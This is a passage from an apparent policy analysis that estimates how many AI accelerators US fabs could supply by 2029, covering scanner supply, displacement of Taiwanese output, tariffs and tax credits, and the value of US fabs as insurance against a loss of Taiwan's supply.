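A US fab with a capacity of 25,000 wafers a month would need roughly six to eleven EUV scanners. ASML's current model can process 195 wafers an hour. If it averages 60% of that speed over a month and each wafer needs 20 EUV exposures, one scanner can handle about 4,300 wafers a month, and the fab needs six. At 40% of the rated speed and 25 exposures per wafer, it needs eleven. At that capacity, the second and third Arizona fabs would together need 12 to 22 scanners. That is 5–10% of the 220 ASML would make from 2026 to 2028 if it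 produced 60 in the first year and 80 in each of the next two.

While ASML is sold out, every scanner that goes to TSMC's Phoenix fabs could have gone to another fab. If TSMC's allotment is fixed, that other fab is in Taiwan. If the Arizona plans won TSMC a larger allotment, the extra scanners came from another chipmaker, possibly a memory maker, since memory accounted for 46% of ASML's equipment sales in the third quarter of 2026. Moving scanners from memory fabs to make more logic dies would not help AI chip supply in a year when HBM was the scarcest part.

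In July TSMC said it foresaw no bottleneck to its expansion plans, but in October it called equipment supply tight. Both statements can be true if TSMC has enough tools for its plans but would struggle to get more. In that case, an Arizona fab already in the plans will get its tools, but TSMC will find it hard to buy replacements for Taiwan.

Two things loosen the limit that scanner supply puts on chip output. First, chipmakers can upgrade scanners they already own. Tom's Hardware reports that an upgrade can raise the current model's output from 195 wafers an hour to 230, an 18% gain, and ASML says demand for upgrades is strong. Second, a shortage of buildings could hold back output before a shortage of scanners does. Jacobs notes that ASML's customers still need enough cleanroom space and power to run the scanners. TSMC finished the building for its second Arizona fab in 2025. If its cleanrooms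 in Taiwan are full when new scanners arrive, TSMC can use the scanners sooner by installing them in an empty cleanroom in Phoenix.

ASML's sales show little sign so far that equipment is moving away from Taiwan. Taiwan accounted for 32% of ASML's equipment sales in the third quarter, and the United States for 13%. These figures cover only one quarter, and they include older types of machine and sales to memory fabs as well as equipment for leading-edge logic.

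### Engineers and Taiwan's own limits

TSMC employs more than 3,500 people in Arizona, according to IBTimes UK. Most workers hired in Phoenix would never have worked in Tainan, so they add to the company's total workforce, but engineers sent from Taiwan to start up a fab do not. The third fab will need people who know N2 while TSMC is also expanding N2 production in Taiwan, so starting up that fab will probably take some output away from Taiwan.

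US fabs would add more to the total chip supply if Taiwan were nearing the limit of how many fabs it can support. Electricity is the biggest concern, because new fabs use a great deal of it while Taiwan is phasing out nuclear power. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* describes the pressure on the grid as immense. But the United States also has power problems. TechSoda quotes LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman as saying that waits for transformers stretch as far as 2029.

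Taiwan's other limits are water, land and labor. TSMC trucked in water during the 2021 drought. In 2023 it dropped a site in Longtan, near Hsinchu, after residents objected to losing their land. Taiwan has one of the world's lowest birth rates, which will make engineers harder to find in the long run.

None of this has yet stopped TSMC from expanding in Taiwan. In October 2026 it announced an extra 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, which should begin volume production in the first half of 2028, no more than 20 months later. Such a short interval suggests that TSMC already had land, and perhaps a building, available. If it can still add a fab in Taiwan that quickly, it could probably have put much of its planned Arizona capacity there too. Taiwan's limits are therefore a better argument for US fabs in the 2030s than for those that will produce chips before 2030.

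### Whether customers would have ordered less

A US fab could also add to supply by attracting orders that TSMC would not otherwise have received. Industry sources cited by TrendForce in 2025 said US customers wanted local capacity. TSMC said it made its July investment because of demand from its leading US customers.

But customers can want some wafers from Arizona and still accept wafers from Taiwan. They have few alternatives to TSMC, which makes more than 90% of the world's advanced chips, according to a CNBC estimate cited in the Ukrainian-language UA.News report *TSMC розпочала п'яту фазу чипового кампусу в Аризоні за $265 млрд*. Apple sells products containing its Arizona chips in many countries, and it appears to use those chips in the same way as chips from Taiwan.

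The shortage makes lost orders even less likely to matter. On TSMC's July call, Robert Sanders of Deutsche Bank said he thought analysts were assuming that demand for 3-nanometre and newer chips was 30–50% above what TSMC could supply. Wei said only that the gap was "very big". If demand was 30% above supply, it could have been 20% lower without a US site and still have exceeded supply by 4%.

If TSMC had refused to build in the United States, some customers might have paid Intel or Samsung to expand there instead. Some of TSMC's Arizona output may therefore replace wafers that its competitors would have made in the US.

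### How much of the output is extra

Public evidence can't establish the displacement rate, because no one can observe what TSMC would have built without Arizona. The next table gives estimates based on the evidence above. It uses the rounded central wafer totals for chips shipped in 2029, and its ranges reflect only uncertainty about displacement.

| | Leading-edge wafers | Share displaced | Net addition, in wafers |
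|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC in Arizona | 570,000 | 75% (50–100%) | 140,000 (0–285,000) |
| Intel, and Samsung in Taylor | 840,000 | 50% (25–75%) | 420,000 (210,000–630,000) |

The central estimate assumes that TSMC would have made nine-tenths of the first fab's wafers in Taiwan anyway, since it planned that fab when it could easily have expanded at home. For the second and third fabs, the assumed share falls to two-thirds because TSMC now wants more capacity than it can build, which makes extra cleanrooms useful. The share is still high because the scanners inside those cleanrooms are scarce.

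Intel's and Samsung's US fabs displace less production because neither company would have built in Taiwan. Before the current scanner shortage, Intel had also bought much of the equipment it now uses to make 18A wafers. But Samsung could have put its Taylor machines in South Korea, and both companies will compete for ASML's output in 2027 and 2028. Their larger net addition will do little directly for AI chip supply, since most of the chips will go into laptops, server CPUs, cars and robots.

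These rates are judgements, and someone who thinks cleanrooms are scarcer than scanners could reasonably put TSMC's at 50%. Counting all of Arizona's output as new supply implies a rate near zero, which would be hard to defend.

### What policy can change in time

Government policy can affect US fab output before 2030 mainly by helping companies fill buildings that already exist or are well under way. The table shows the position in early December 2026.

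| Measure | Current position | Effect on chips shipped before 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| CHIPS Act grants | TSMC's award covers its first three fabs | small |
| Investment tax credit | 35%, for projects begun by the end of 2026 | some, by making tools cheaper |
| Section 232 chip tariff | 25% on a few chips, with data centres exempt | almost none |
| US–Taiwan agreement | partly in effect, with exemptions still under negotiation | very small |
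| Government stake in Intel | about 10% when agreed in August 2025 | small |

### Grants and the tax credit

TSMC's grant became final in November 2024, the same quarter its first Arizona fab began volume production. The prospect of the grant may have influenced TSMC's decision to build in Arizona. But the company has more than enough cash to finish the second and third fabs, so paying out the rest of the grant is unlikely to speed them up.

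Local tax breaks can also affect where TSMC builds. The Korea Times reports that TSMC is considering a $22.6 billion fab in Brazos County, Texas, and has told local officials that its decision depends heavily on a property tax cut. The fab hasn't broken ground, so it can't add chips before 2030. If TSMC would otherwise build it elsewhere, the tax break would affect where later chips are made more than how many.

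The investment tax credit has more influence before 2030 because it also covers tools. Congress set it at 25% in 2022, and the tax law of July 2025 raised it to 35% for property that enters service after 2025. That law kept the original deadline, so unless Congress extends it, construction must begin by 31 December 2026 to qualify. A fab begun by then can still earn the credit on qualifying tools that arrive later.

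The 35% tax credit is large enough to cover the extra capital cost of building in the United States. If a US fab costs 20–40% more to build than a Taiwanese one, the company pays 78–91% of the Taiwanese price after the credit. This calculation leaves out Taiwan's own tax breaks and the higher cost of running a US fab.

Companies with half-empty buildings stand to gain most before 2030. For every $10 billion that Intel spends on qualifying tools for Fab 52, the government returns $3.5 billion, which could let Intel install more tools in 2027 and 2028. But ASML can make only a limited number of scanners, so some of the added equipment will be diverted from other countries.

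The credit's deadline gives companies a reason to break ground before they need to. TSMC began its fifth Arizona phase on 4 December, and Samsung plans to begin its second Taylor fab by the end of the month. Neither is likely to produce chips before 2030. Both companies also have commercial reasons to build, so the credit may have affected only the start dates.

### Tariffs on chips

Section 232 of a 1962 trade law lets the president tax imports after the Commerce Department investigates their effect on national security (Council on Foreign Relations, *A Guide to Trump's Section 232 Tariffs, in Maps*). The department's chip investigation found that the United States fully makes only about 10% of the chips it needs (Cassidy Levy Kent, *Initial Section 232 Actions On Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced*, 2026). The chip tariff survived when the Supreme Court struck down other Trump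 tariffs in February, because those rested on a different law.

It took effect on 15 January 2026 at 25% and covers very little. A chip has to fall within one of two narrow bands of computing performance and memory bandwidth, which Mondaq's *Presidential Action On Semiconductors And Critical Minerals Under Section 232* sets out:

- a performance score of 14,000–17,500 and a bandwidth of 4,500–5,000 gigabytes per second;
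- a performance score of 20,800–21,100 and a bandwidth of 5,800–6,200 gigabytes per second.

These bands include two older accelerators, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, according to *Trump enacts 25% tariff on chips* (Buchwald and Eadicicco, 2026). Trump had earlier said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China if the US government took 25%. The tariff looks designed partly to collect that share when the chips pass through the United States. *Trump Administration Adopts A Dual-Track Approach To Restore U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership* (Foley Hoag, 2026) notes that the rules limit the duty refunds that importers normally claim when they re-export goods.

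Chips for US data centres are exempt from the tariff if the site adds more than 100 megawatts of demand for AI work. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, credits the exemption with letting in $143.2 billion of processing units almost untaxed in the first half of 2026. Part of that trade would have escaped the tariff anyway, because Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators have a memory bandwidth of about 8,000 gigabytes per second, well above both bands the tariff covers.

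The exemption could still end. The Commerce Department was due to report on it by 1 July but had not published its findings by late August, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026). The Computer and Communications Industry Association estimates that a 25% tariff on data centres would cost the US economy $90 billion a year and cause companies to cancel, delay or move about $450 billion of planned capacity. The association represents large technology companies that would pay the tariff, so its figures are probably at the high end.

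Lutnick said in September that companies producing in the United States would pay no duty and that others should expect tariffs, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). According to 聯合新聞網's *半導體業闖過頭關 備戰232條款*, the US government had still not announced a broader chip tariff by late November. On 25 November it proposed separate tariffs on 14 economies but exempted chips, servers and most chipmaking equipment. A final decision is due by 11 March 2027, according to Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here's what isn't*.

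A broader tariff would come too late to bring a new US fab into production before 2030. It could encourage TSMC to send scanners to Phoenix instead of Tainan, which would raise the US-made share of chips but leave world supply roughly unchanged. If the tariff made accelerators too expensive for some US data centres, buyers in other countries would take the chips while the shortage lasted.

Taxing chipmaking equipment, an option the January order leaves open, would do more harm. A current EUV scanner costs roughly $180 million, so a 25% duty would add $45 million, and a fab that needs six would pay $270 million more for those machines alone. TSMC could afford this, but Intel and Samsung would have another reason to delay buying tools until they had firm orders.

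### The US–Taiwan agreement

The United States and Taiwan announced a trade and investment agreement on 15 January 2026, the day the chip tariff took effect. Taiwanese companies would invest $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan would provide at least another $250 billion in credit guarantees, according to Foley Hoag. In return, companies that build US chip capacity would get better treatment under the Section 232 tariffs.

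The central term is a quota that lets a Taiwanese company import 2.5 times the US capacity it is building, free of the tariff, during construction. The Commerce Department's January outline reduces the multiple to 1.5 once the fab is finished. If TSMC builds a fab with a capacity of 25,000 wafers a month, it can import chips from 62,500 Taiwanese wafers a month tariff-free during construction and 37,500 afterwards.

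This formula rewards planned capacity and gives a fab under construction a larger quota than a finished one, so TSMC has a good reason to start US fabs but a weaker reason to finish them quickly. The quota also protects exports from Taiwan, so it doesn't require TSMC to close or shrink anything there. For now the quota has little practical value, because most of the chips it would protect don't face a tariff yet.

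Taiwan's cabinet says the tariff on imports above the quota would be at most 15%, with no other tariff on top. An earlier UDN report instead described 15% as the minimum for chips returning from Taiwan. If the United States gives another country a lower rate, Taiwan will get that rate too.

On 4 December Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, told parliament that his government was still negotiating which chip suppliers the US tariff exemption would cover, according to 聯合新聞網's *半導體赴美投資享2.5倍豁免 經部力爭晶片鏈豁免美關稅*. He wants it to include makers of tools and materials. The government considers the investment memorandum ready to use, but the wider trade agreement still has to go to parliament.

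Taiwan opened a first round of financing worth $800 million in July, about 0.3% of the $250 billion in promised guarantees, and won't open a second until it sees how the first goes. TSMC doesn't need the money, but smaller suppliers might. A chemical or parts plant near Phoenix could help existing fabs run more smoothly before 2030.

### The government's stake in Intel

In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy about 10% of Intel for $8.9 billion. Around $5.7 billion of that was CHIPS Act money that Intel had been awarded but not yet received, and the rest came from a programme to make secure chips for the military. The deal gave Intel little money beyond what the government had already promised, but it brought the payment forward and removed most of the construction milestones attached to the grant.

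The government's $8.9 billion investment is less than half of Intel's capital budget for 2026. Intel has since raised far more by selling shares, which will have diluted the government's stake unless the government bought some of them. The main limit on Intel's output of AI chips before 2030 is now the lack of a named accelerator customer rather than a lack of money.

The government could help more by persuading chip designers to use Intel. It now profits if Intel succeeds, and it can press designers because it decides which of them get tariff exemptions and export licences. But even a designer that agreed today would need about two years to prepare a chip, so nearly all the resulting wafers would arrive after 2029.

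## How many AI accelerators US wafers could yield by 2029

US fabs should start about 118,000 leading-edge wafers a month from July 2028 to June 2029, the period that supplies the chips shipped in 2029. In the central estimates, TSMC's Arizona site accounts for 48,000 of them, and Intel and Samsung together for 70,000. The number of accelerators these wafers yield depends on how many dies fit on a wafer, what share of the dies work, how many dies each accelerator needs, and what share of the wafers carry AI chips.

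### Dies per wafer

The usual approximation for the number of whole dies on a wafer is:

N = πd²/(4A) − πd/√(2A)

Here d is the diameter of the wafer and A is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. A 300 mm wafer has enough area for 88 dies of 800 mm², but about 24 are lost at the edge, which leaves 64.

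Larger chips lose a greater share of the wafer at its edge. A 100 mm² phone processor is an eighth the size of the large die, but ten times as many fit on a wafer. *Methodology*, by the research group Epoch AI, also allows for an unusable 3 mm rim, which lowers the count for the large die to 61.

### How many dies work

At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, BlueFin's estimate for Intel's 18A process, only 45% of 800 mm² dies would have no defects. Another 36% would have exactly one.

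Many defective dies are still worth selling. An AI die repeats the same small processing core many times, so designers include more cores than the product needs and switch off the faulty ones. Rescuing half of the dies with a single defect would raise yield from 45% to 63%, and rescuing all of them would raise it to 81%. Epoch AI assumes 50–85% for advanced processes, so 60% is a reasonable and slightly cautious figure for a large die. Companies sell some rescued dies as slower products, so a count of accelerators can slightly overstate their computing power.

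### From wafers to accelerators

The whole calculation is:

accelerators per year = 12 × W × a × N × y × p ÷ k

- W is the number of wafers a fab starts each month.
- a is the share of those wafers that carry AI accelerator dies.
- N is the number of dies on a wafer, and y is the share that work.
- p is the share of packages that work.
- k is the number of logic dies in each accelerator.

Suppose a fab starts 20,000 wafers a month, all for AI, with 64 dies on each wafer. If 60% of the dies work, no package fails and each accelerator needs two dies, the fab supplies 4.6 million accelerators a year, or about 19 per wafer.

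TSMC's first Arizona fab is about that size, but it will supply far fewer accelerators because most of its wafers go into other products. The table varies only a.

| Share of wafers for AI accelerators | Accelerators a year |
|---|---|
| 100% | 4.6 million |
| 50% | 2.3 million |
| 27.5% (everything left if Apple takes 14,500 wafers a month) | 1.3 million |
| 10% | 0.5 million |

Even 19 accelerators per wafer is probably too many. SemiAnalysis's *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) estimates that a quarter of TSMC's 437,000 3-nanometre phone wafers could make 700,000 extra Rubin processors, or only six per wafer. The same wafers could instead make 1.5 million of Google's TPU v7 accelerators, or 14 per wafer. The paper doesn't explain the low figure for Rubin, but part of the reason may be that Rubin servers also need CPUs and network switches made on 3-nanometre wafers.

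Accelerators also contain smaller logic dies that the illustration leaves out, and these are sometimes made on a different process. AMD's MI400 combines N2 compute dies with N3 dies for other functions, so a single accelerator could contain dies from two fabs in two countries. The estimates below use k = 3 to allow for these smaller dies. That gives 13 accelerators per wafer, which is close to the TPU figure and about midway between 6 and 19.

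### AI's share of leading-edge wafers

AI accelerators used a small share of the world's advanced wafers until recently. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon took about 10% of TSMC's advanced logic capacity in 2025, up from 7% in 2024. Its earlier estimate was 12%. Both imply roughly 400,000 wafers, and the percentages differ mainly because the earlier estimate uses a smaller world total, 3.2–3.5 million wafers instead of 3.8 million.

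The true share could be higher. By Epoch AI's figures, the four companies' logic wafers and CoWoS packaging cost $15.3 billion in 2025, while TSMC's revenue from AI accelerators was $21–23 billion. If the whole difference came from wafers at $17,500 each, AI's share would be about 20%. More likely, TSMC's category is broader, since Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* leaves out several designers, including Meta, Microsoft and Tesla.

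The share rose sharply in 2026 as Nvidia, Google and Amazon moved to N3. Chiam and colleagues estimated in March that AI would take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Their figures include the CPUs and network chips in AI servers, so they aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

By a rough estimate, AI servers are using about 30% of leading-edge wafers in 2026, and accelerator dies alone must take less. TrendForce reports that TSMC's N3 capacity rose from about 130,000 wafers a month early in the year to 160,000–175,000 in the second quarter, which suggests around 2 million wafers for the full year. AI would take almost 1.2 million of them. Blackwell accelerators, on a 5-nanometre-class process, would take another 280,000 if they used as many wafers as all of Nvidia's accelerators did in 2025. TSMC's revenue suggests total leading-edge output of about 5 million wafers.

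In 2025, TSMC could have doubled the number of accelerator dies without a new fab by moving another 10% of its advanced wafers to AI. That is much harder at 3 nanometres once AI customers have most of the wafers, so increasing supply depends more on new fabs.

### World output to 2029

Two methods give different estimates of how many wafers the world will use for accelerators shipped in 2029. The first starts from Epoch AI's figure of 400,000 wafers for 2025. TSMC's January forecast implies that its accelerator revenue will be about six times as high in 2029 as in 2025. If revenue per wafer stays the same, that means about 2.4 million wafers in 2029.

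The other estimate starts from DIGITIMES's forecast of 26 million high-end accelerators in 2027. At 13 per wafer, those would take 2 million wafers. If wafer demand then grows by 30% a year, it will reach 3.4 million wafers in 2029.

A central estimate is 3 million wafers, or 39 million accelerators. This is closer to the higher figure because TSMC now expects faster growth than it did in January. World leading-edge output might then be about 7 million wafers a year, allowing for TSMC's planned N2 and N3 capacity and for Intel's and Samsung's US fabs. AI accelerators would use a little over 40% of that output, about four times their share in 2025.

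### Which US wafers will carry AI chips

No company publishes the share of its US wafers that go to accelerators, so the next table gives judgements for TSMC's Arizona fabs.

| Arizona fab | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (N4) | 5% | 15% | 30% |
| Second (N3) | 25% | 50% | 70% |
| Third (N2, A16) | 10% | 20% | 40% |

Apple's and AMD's orders keep the first fab's accelerator share low, and newer accelerators will replace Blackwell before 2029. The second fab should have the highest share because so many accelerator designs now use N3. Its central estimate is still well below the 86% forecast, because that forecast includes CPUs and network chips and Apple is the Phoenix site's largest customer.

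The third fab will probably serve phones and CPUs first. AMD plans to make its sixth-generation EPYC server CPUs on the 2-nanometre process in Phoenix, GeekRadar reports. SemiAnalysis projects that Apple's share will fall from nearly 100% at N3 to less than half at N2 as AI customers take more, but that still leaves Apple with a large claim on the third fab's first wafers.

Intel and Samsung add 60,000 accelerator wafers for 2029 in the central case, as estimated earlier, with a range from zero to 290,000. The assumption is 20,000 for 2028 (zero to 100,000) and zero for 2027. The next table combines the central-case figures for 2029.

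| Source | Wafers started | Share for accelerators | Accelerator wafers | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, first Arizona fab | 240,000 | 15% | 36,000 | 470,000 |
| TSMC, second Arizona fab | 260,000 | 50% | 130,000 | 1,690,000 |
| TSMC, third Arizona fab | 70,000 | 20% | 14,000 | 180,000 |
| Intel and Samsung | 840,000 | 7% | 60,000 | 780,000 |
| All | 1,410,000 | 17% | 240,000 | 3,120,000 |

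More than half of the accelerators would come from one fab that hasn't yet made a chip for a customer. Intel and Samsung would start 60% of the wafers but supply only a quarter of the accelerators.

### Low, central and high cases

The cases below count wafers started early enough to ship in each year, using the capacities, ramps and production times already described. They allow two months between finishing a logic wafer and selling the accelerator, slightly less than the roughly ten weeks Epoch AI assumes. They also assume 13 accelerators per wafer.

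| Shipped in | Case | Arizona wafers, all products | US accelerator wafers | Accelerators | Share of world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | low | 240,000 | 12,000 | 0.2 million | 0.6% |
| 2027 | central | 240,000 | 36,000 | 0.5 million | 2% |
| 2027 | high | 300,000 | 90,000 | 1.2 million | 4.5% |
| 2028 | low | 240,000 | 12,000 | 0.2 million | 0.5% |
| 2028 | central | 315,000 | 95,000 | 1.2 million | 4% |
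| 2028 | high | 480,000 | 315,000 | 4.1 million | 13% |
| 2029 | low | 290,000 | 24,000 | 0.3 million | 0.8% |
| 2029 | central | 570,000 | 240,000 | 3.1 million | 8% |
| 2029 | high | 870,000 | 720,000 | 9.3 million | 24% |

In the central case, US wafers supply 4.8 million accelerators over the three years, about 5% of the world total. Almost two-thirds of those 4.8 million ship in 2029. For scale, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. A year at that rate would equal the central US figure for 2029.

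The low and high cases are both unlikely, since each requires every fab's schedule and every customer's orders to push output in the same direction. The high case also requires Intel or Samsung to win large accelerator orders, which neither has announced.

### Converting to computing power

Counting accelerators gives a small chip from 2024 the same weight as a large one from 2029. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* instead converts each chip to H100-equivalents, dividing its peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2023 and 2024. A TPU v7 counts as about 2.3, while the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, counts as 0.15. The measure ignores differences in memory and networking, which affect how fast a chip runs in practice.

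Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and that this total has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. That implies sales of around 14 million H100-equivalents in 2025 alone. Epoch AI also finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If that continues, sales will reach 35 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 88 million in 2027.

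The 2027 figure works out to 3.4 H100-equivalents for each of DIGITIMES's 26 million accelerators. In Epoch AI's data, the average for Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon was only 0.6 in the third quarter of 2024. Computing power per accelerator would thus be rising by about 80% a year. That rate is probably a little too high, because DIGITIMES leaves out weaker chips that Epoch AI counts.

At that pace, if US-made accelerators are on average a year behind the world's mix in 2029, 8% of accelerators would provide only 4–5% of new computing power, or 2–3% if they are two years behind. Arizona gets new processes two to five years after Taiwan, but accelerator designers adopt them late. Nvidia began shipping N3 accelerators only in 2026, about a year before the second Arizona fab is due to start making N3 wafers, so a lag of about a year for US-made accelerators seems reasonable.

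### Applying the three tests

In the central case, the **US-made share** is 8% in 2029. That is above a threshold of 5%, slightly below 10% and far below 20%. The share would be 10% if world output were 2.4 million wafers and 7% if it were 3.4 million.

Reaching 10% would take another 60,000 accelerator wafers. TSMC could supply them by giving AI customers 73% of the second fab's output instead of 50%. That is plausible while demand for N3 is this strong, but a delay at the fab is at least as plausible. The share is therefore somewhat more likely to be below 10% than above it.

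The **net addition** is smaller. It depends on how many extra wafers TSMC makes in total and how many of them go to AI customers, not on which chips TSMC makes in Phoenix. If Apple takes more wafers from Arizona, it needs fewer from Taiwan, and Nvidia can use the Taiwan wafers Apple no longer needs.

Under the central displacement estimates, TSMC's Arizona fabs add 140,000 wafers to world supply for 2029. If half go to accelerators, that gives 70,000 accelerator wafers. Half is slightly more than AI's expected share of all leading-edge wafers, but TSMC has been favouring AI customers. Intel and Samsung add another 30,000 after displacement. Together, these 100,000 wafers would make 1.3 million accelerators, a little over 3% of world supply. If supply grows by 55% a year, the world would reach the same level about four weeks later without US fabs.

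The direct addition ranges from zero to 11%. It is zero if Arizona's output displaces Taiwanese wafers one for one and Intel and Samsung win no accelerator orders. It reaches 11% if only half of Arizona's output displaces Taiwanese wafers, AI customers get all the extra TSMC wafers, and only a quarter of Intel's and Samsung's output displaces other supply.

These figures leave out the TSMC wafer capacity that Intel and Samsung free up by making other products. If that capacity equaled a tenth of the two companies' remaining net addition and all went to AI, it would add about 39,000 wafers and raise the central figure to between 4% and 5%. An addition of 3–5% is useful to buyers but hard to call a material change in world supply.

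The **share of unmet demand** depends on how severe the shortage is in 2029. A net addition of 3.4% would fill:

- about a third of a 10% gap;
- about a sixth of a 20% gap;
- about a twelfth of a 40% gap.

Robert Sanders's figure of 30–50% was for the gap between supply and demand for 3-nanometre and newer chips in mid-2026. If accelerators faced a gap of that size in 2029, US fabs would fill 7–11% of it. They would fill a larger share if the gap were smaller.

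### What packaging and memory would take away

The calculation so far assumes enough packaging capacity and memory for every working logic die. At 5 to 10 accelerators per CoWoS wafer, the 3.1 million in the central case need 26,000 to 52,000 wafers of packaging capacity a month. That is 10–24% of the capacity analysts expect TSMC to have at the end of 2028, though some US-made dies will go to Intel's or Samsung's own packaging lines.

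Suppose the world has logic dies for 39 million accelerators in 2029 but memory for only 35 million. If memory makers cut every buyer's supply by the same proportion, the number of US-made accelerators falls from 3.1 million to 2.8 million, and the US share stays at 8%. But the net addition from US fabs falls to zero, because fabs elsewhere would have made enough logic dies for all 35 million.

The net addition is only 1.3 million of the 39 million accelerators, so a 3.4% shortfall in memory or packaging relative to logic would cancel it. None of the 2029 forecasts is accurate enough to rule out a shortfall that small.

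The main bottleneck in AI chip production has changed twice in two years. Epoch AI estimates that the four big designers used 98–99% of CoWoS capacity in late 2024 and early 2025, but only 83–86% in the rest of 2025, while their share of HBM rose to 97% by the end of that year. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues judged that N3 wafers had become the main constraint and that the packaging shortage was easing, partly because TSMC had no reason to build packaging lines for wafers it couldn't make.

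Memory is the production stage most likely to become the bottleneck again before 2029. Chiam and colleagues expect Nvidia's Rubin Ultra to carry about four times as much HBM as Rubin. If designers keep adding memory at that rate, there could be too little HBM for all the available logic dies, even if HBM output grows quickly.

The count is also lower if accelerators must be packaged in the US to qualify as US-made. Arizona's three fabs supply dies for 2.3 million accelerators in the central case, but TSMC's first packaging plant there could package only 300,000 to 800,000 before 2030, even if it opened in January 2029. Intel could package more in New Mexico, but mainly for customers who had designed their chips for its EMIB technology. Memory would still come mostly from Asia.

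### Which input matters most

The next table starts from the central 3.1 million accelerators in 2029 and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Range tested | Accelerators in 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of US wafers given to accelerators | low to high share at every fab | 1.1–5.9 million |
| US wafers started in time | low to high output at every fab | 1.2–4.7 million |
| Accelerators per wafer | 6.4 to 19.2 | 1.5–4.6 million |
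| Packaging yield (100% in the central case) | 90% to 99% | 2.8–3.1 million |

The allocation of wafers between accelerators and other chips affects the estimate most, changing it by a factor of more than five. Allocation also has the least public evidence of any input, and companies can change it faster than they can build a fab. TSMC could move wafers from phone chips to accelerators within months if the accelerator designs were ready for the same fab.

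The number of accelerators per wafer affects the US count but has little effect on the US share of world output, because larger dies or lower yields than expected everywhere would reduce US and world output together. A company that says how many wafers it will use therefore gives more information than one that says only how many accelerators it will make in the United States.

A delay at TSMC's second Arizona fab would reduce the supply of US-made accelerators more than any other single event. If volume production slipped from the third quarter of 2027 to the third quarter of 2028, US-made accelerators shipped in 2029 would fall from 3.1 million to 1.9 million, or 5% of the world total. The same one-year delay at the third fab would reduce shipments by only about 180,000.

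### How this compares with published forecasts

The best-known forecasts for US chipmaking count wafers or capacity, so they look much better than a forecast of accelerators would. By the estimates above, US fabs would start 1.4 million of the world's roughly 7 million leading-edge wafers for chips shipped in 2029. This 20% share happens to match Raimondo's goal for 2030. But the same fabs would supply 8% of accelerators, because Intel makes mostly its own processors and Apple takes a large part of Arizona's output.

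Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips* (2025) reports TSMC's 30% claim, which is even less useful as a guide to AI supply in 2029. Of the Arizona fabs the claim covers, only the third is due to get tools before 2028, and it would supply about 180,000 accelerators in 2029, less than 0.5% of the world total.

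## What US output would be worth if Taiwan's supply stopped

In the central case, US fabs supply the dies for 8% of the AI accelerators shipped in 2029, and Taiwan supplies most of the rest. If a blockade, war or earthquake stopped Taiwan's output, US fabs could be the largest source left, though they wouldn't make any more chips than before. Supporters of the US fabs therefore value them partly as insurance.

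### The insurance argument

In January 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called Taiwan's dominance in high-end chips the biggest threat to the world economy. He said a blockade would be "an economic apocalypse", according to Mickle's *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, ranked US dependence on Taiwan's chips among the country's greatest vulnerabilities. Mickle also reports that fear of an attack on Taiwan led Elon Musk to seek Tesla's contract with Samsung in Texas.

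Mike Gallagher, a former congressman who now runs Palantir's defence business, applied the argument to AI in September. In his scenario, China blockades Taiwan in 2027 and then invades. By 2028, frontier AI development and data-centre construction have stopped, 聯合新聞網 reports.

Estimates of the world's dependence on Taiwan vary with what they measure. Bessent said Taiwan makes 97% of high-end chips, which Mickle considers slightly too high. Stimson Center's *Would Anyone “Win” a Taiwan Conflict?* gives 92% for logic chips of 10 nanometres and smaller. Bloomberg Economics (2026) puts Taiwan's share of cutting-edge logic at 62%, based on production capacity in 2024, a measure that probably gives more weight to Samsung's and Intel's fabs. The higher figures are a better guide for AI accelerators, because Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon all rely on TSMC.

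The next table compares estimates of the losses. CNA's *彭博：若爆台海戰爭將衝擊全球 歐盟首年經損2兆美元* (2026) and the Russian news site Rambler report that Bloomberg revised its war estimate in June. The 2022 estimate comes from a confidential McKinsey report for the US chip industry, which Mickle's newspaper obtained. The others come from the research firm Rhodium Group and from Vision of Humanity, the Institute for Economics and Peace's website.

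| Estimate | Event | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, February 2026 | US–China war | $10.6 trillion, or 9.6% of world GDP; 6.6% of US GDP |
| Bloomberg, June 2026 | US–China war | over 8% of world GDP; 7.3% of US GDP |
| Bloomberg, February 2026 | year-long blockade | 5.3% of world GDP; 3.2% of US GDP |
| McKinsey, 2022 | loss of Taiwan's chips | $2.5 trillion, or 11% of US output |
| Institute for Economics and Peace | war / blockade | $10 trillion / $2.7 trillion |
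| Rhodium Group | year-long blockade | $1.6 trillion in revenue for chip-using industries |

Rhodium's figure is low partly because it excludes knock-on effects, sanctions and fighting. Bloomberg includes trade and financial shocks, and assumes that industries cut output in proportion to their missing chips. US fabs could reduce only the loss caused by missing chips. Missing chips account for most of the loss in Bloomberg's blockade scenario, but a smaller part in a war that also halts US–China trade.

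A rough calculation shows when the insurance is worth its cost. Let C be the extra cost of US production each year, L the US loss in a cut-off, and s the share of that loss that US fabs would prevent. The insurance pays for itself if the yearly probability of a cut-off is above:

C / (s × L)

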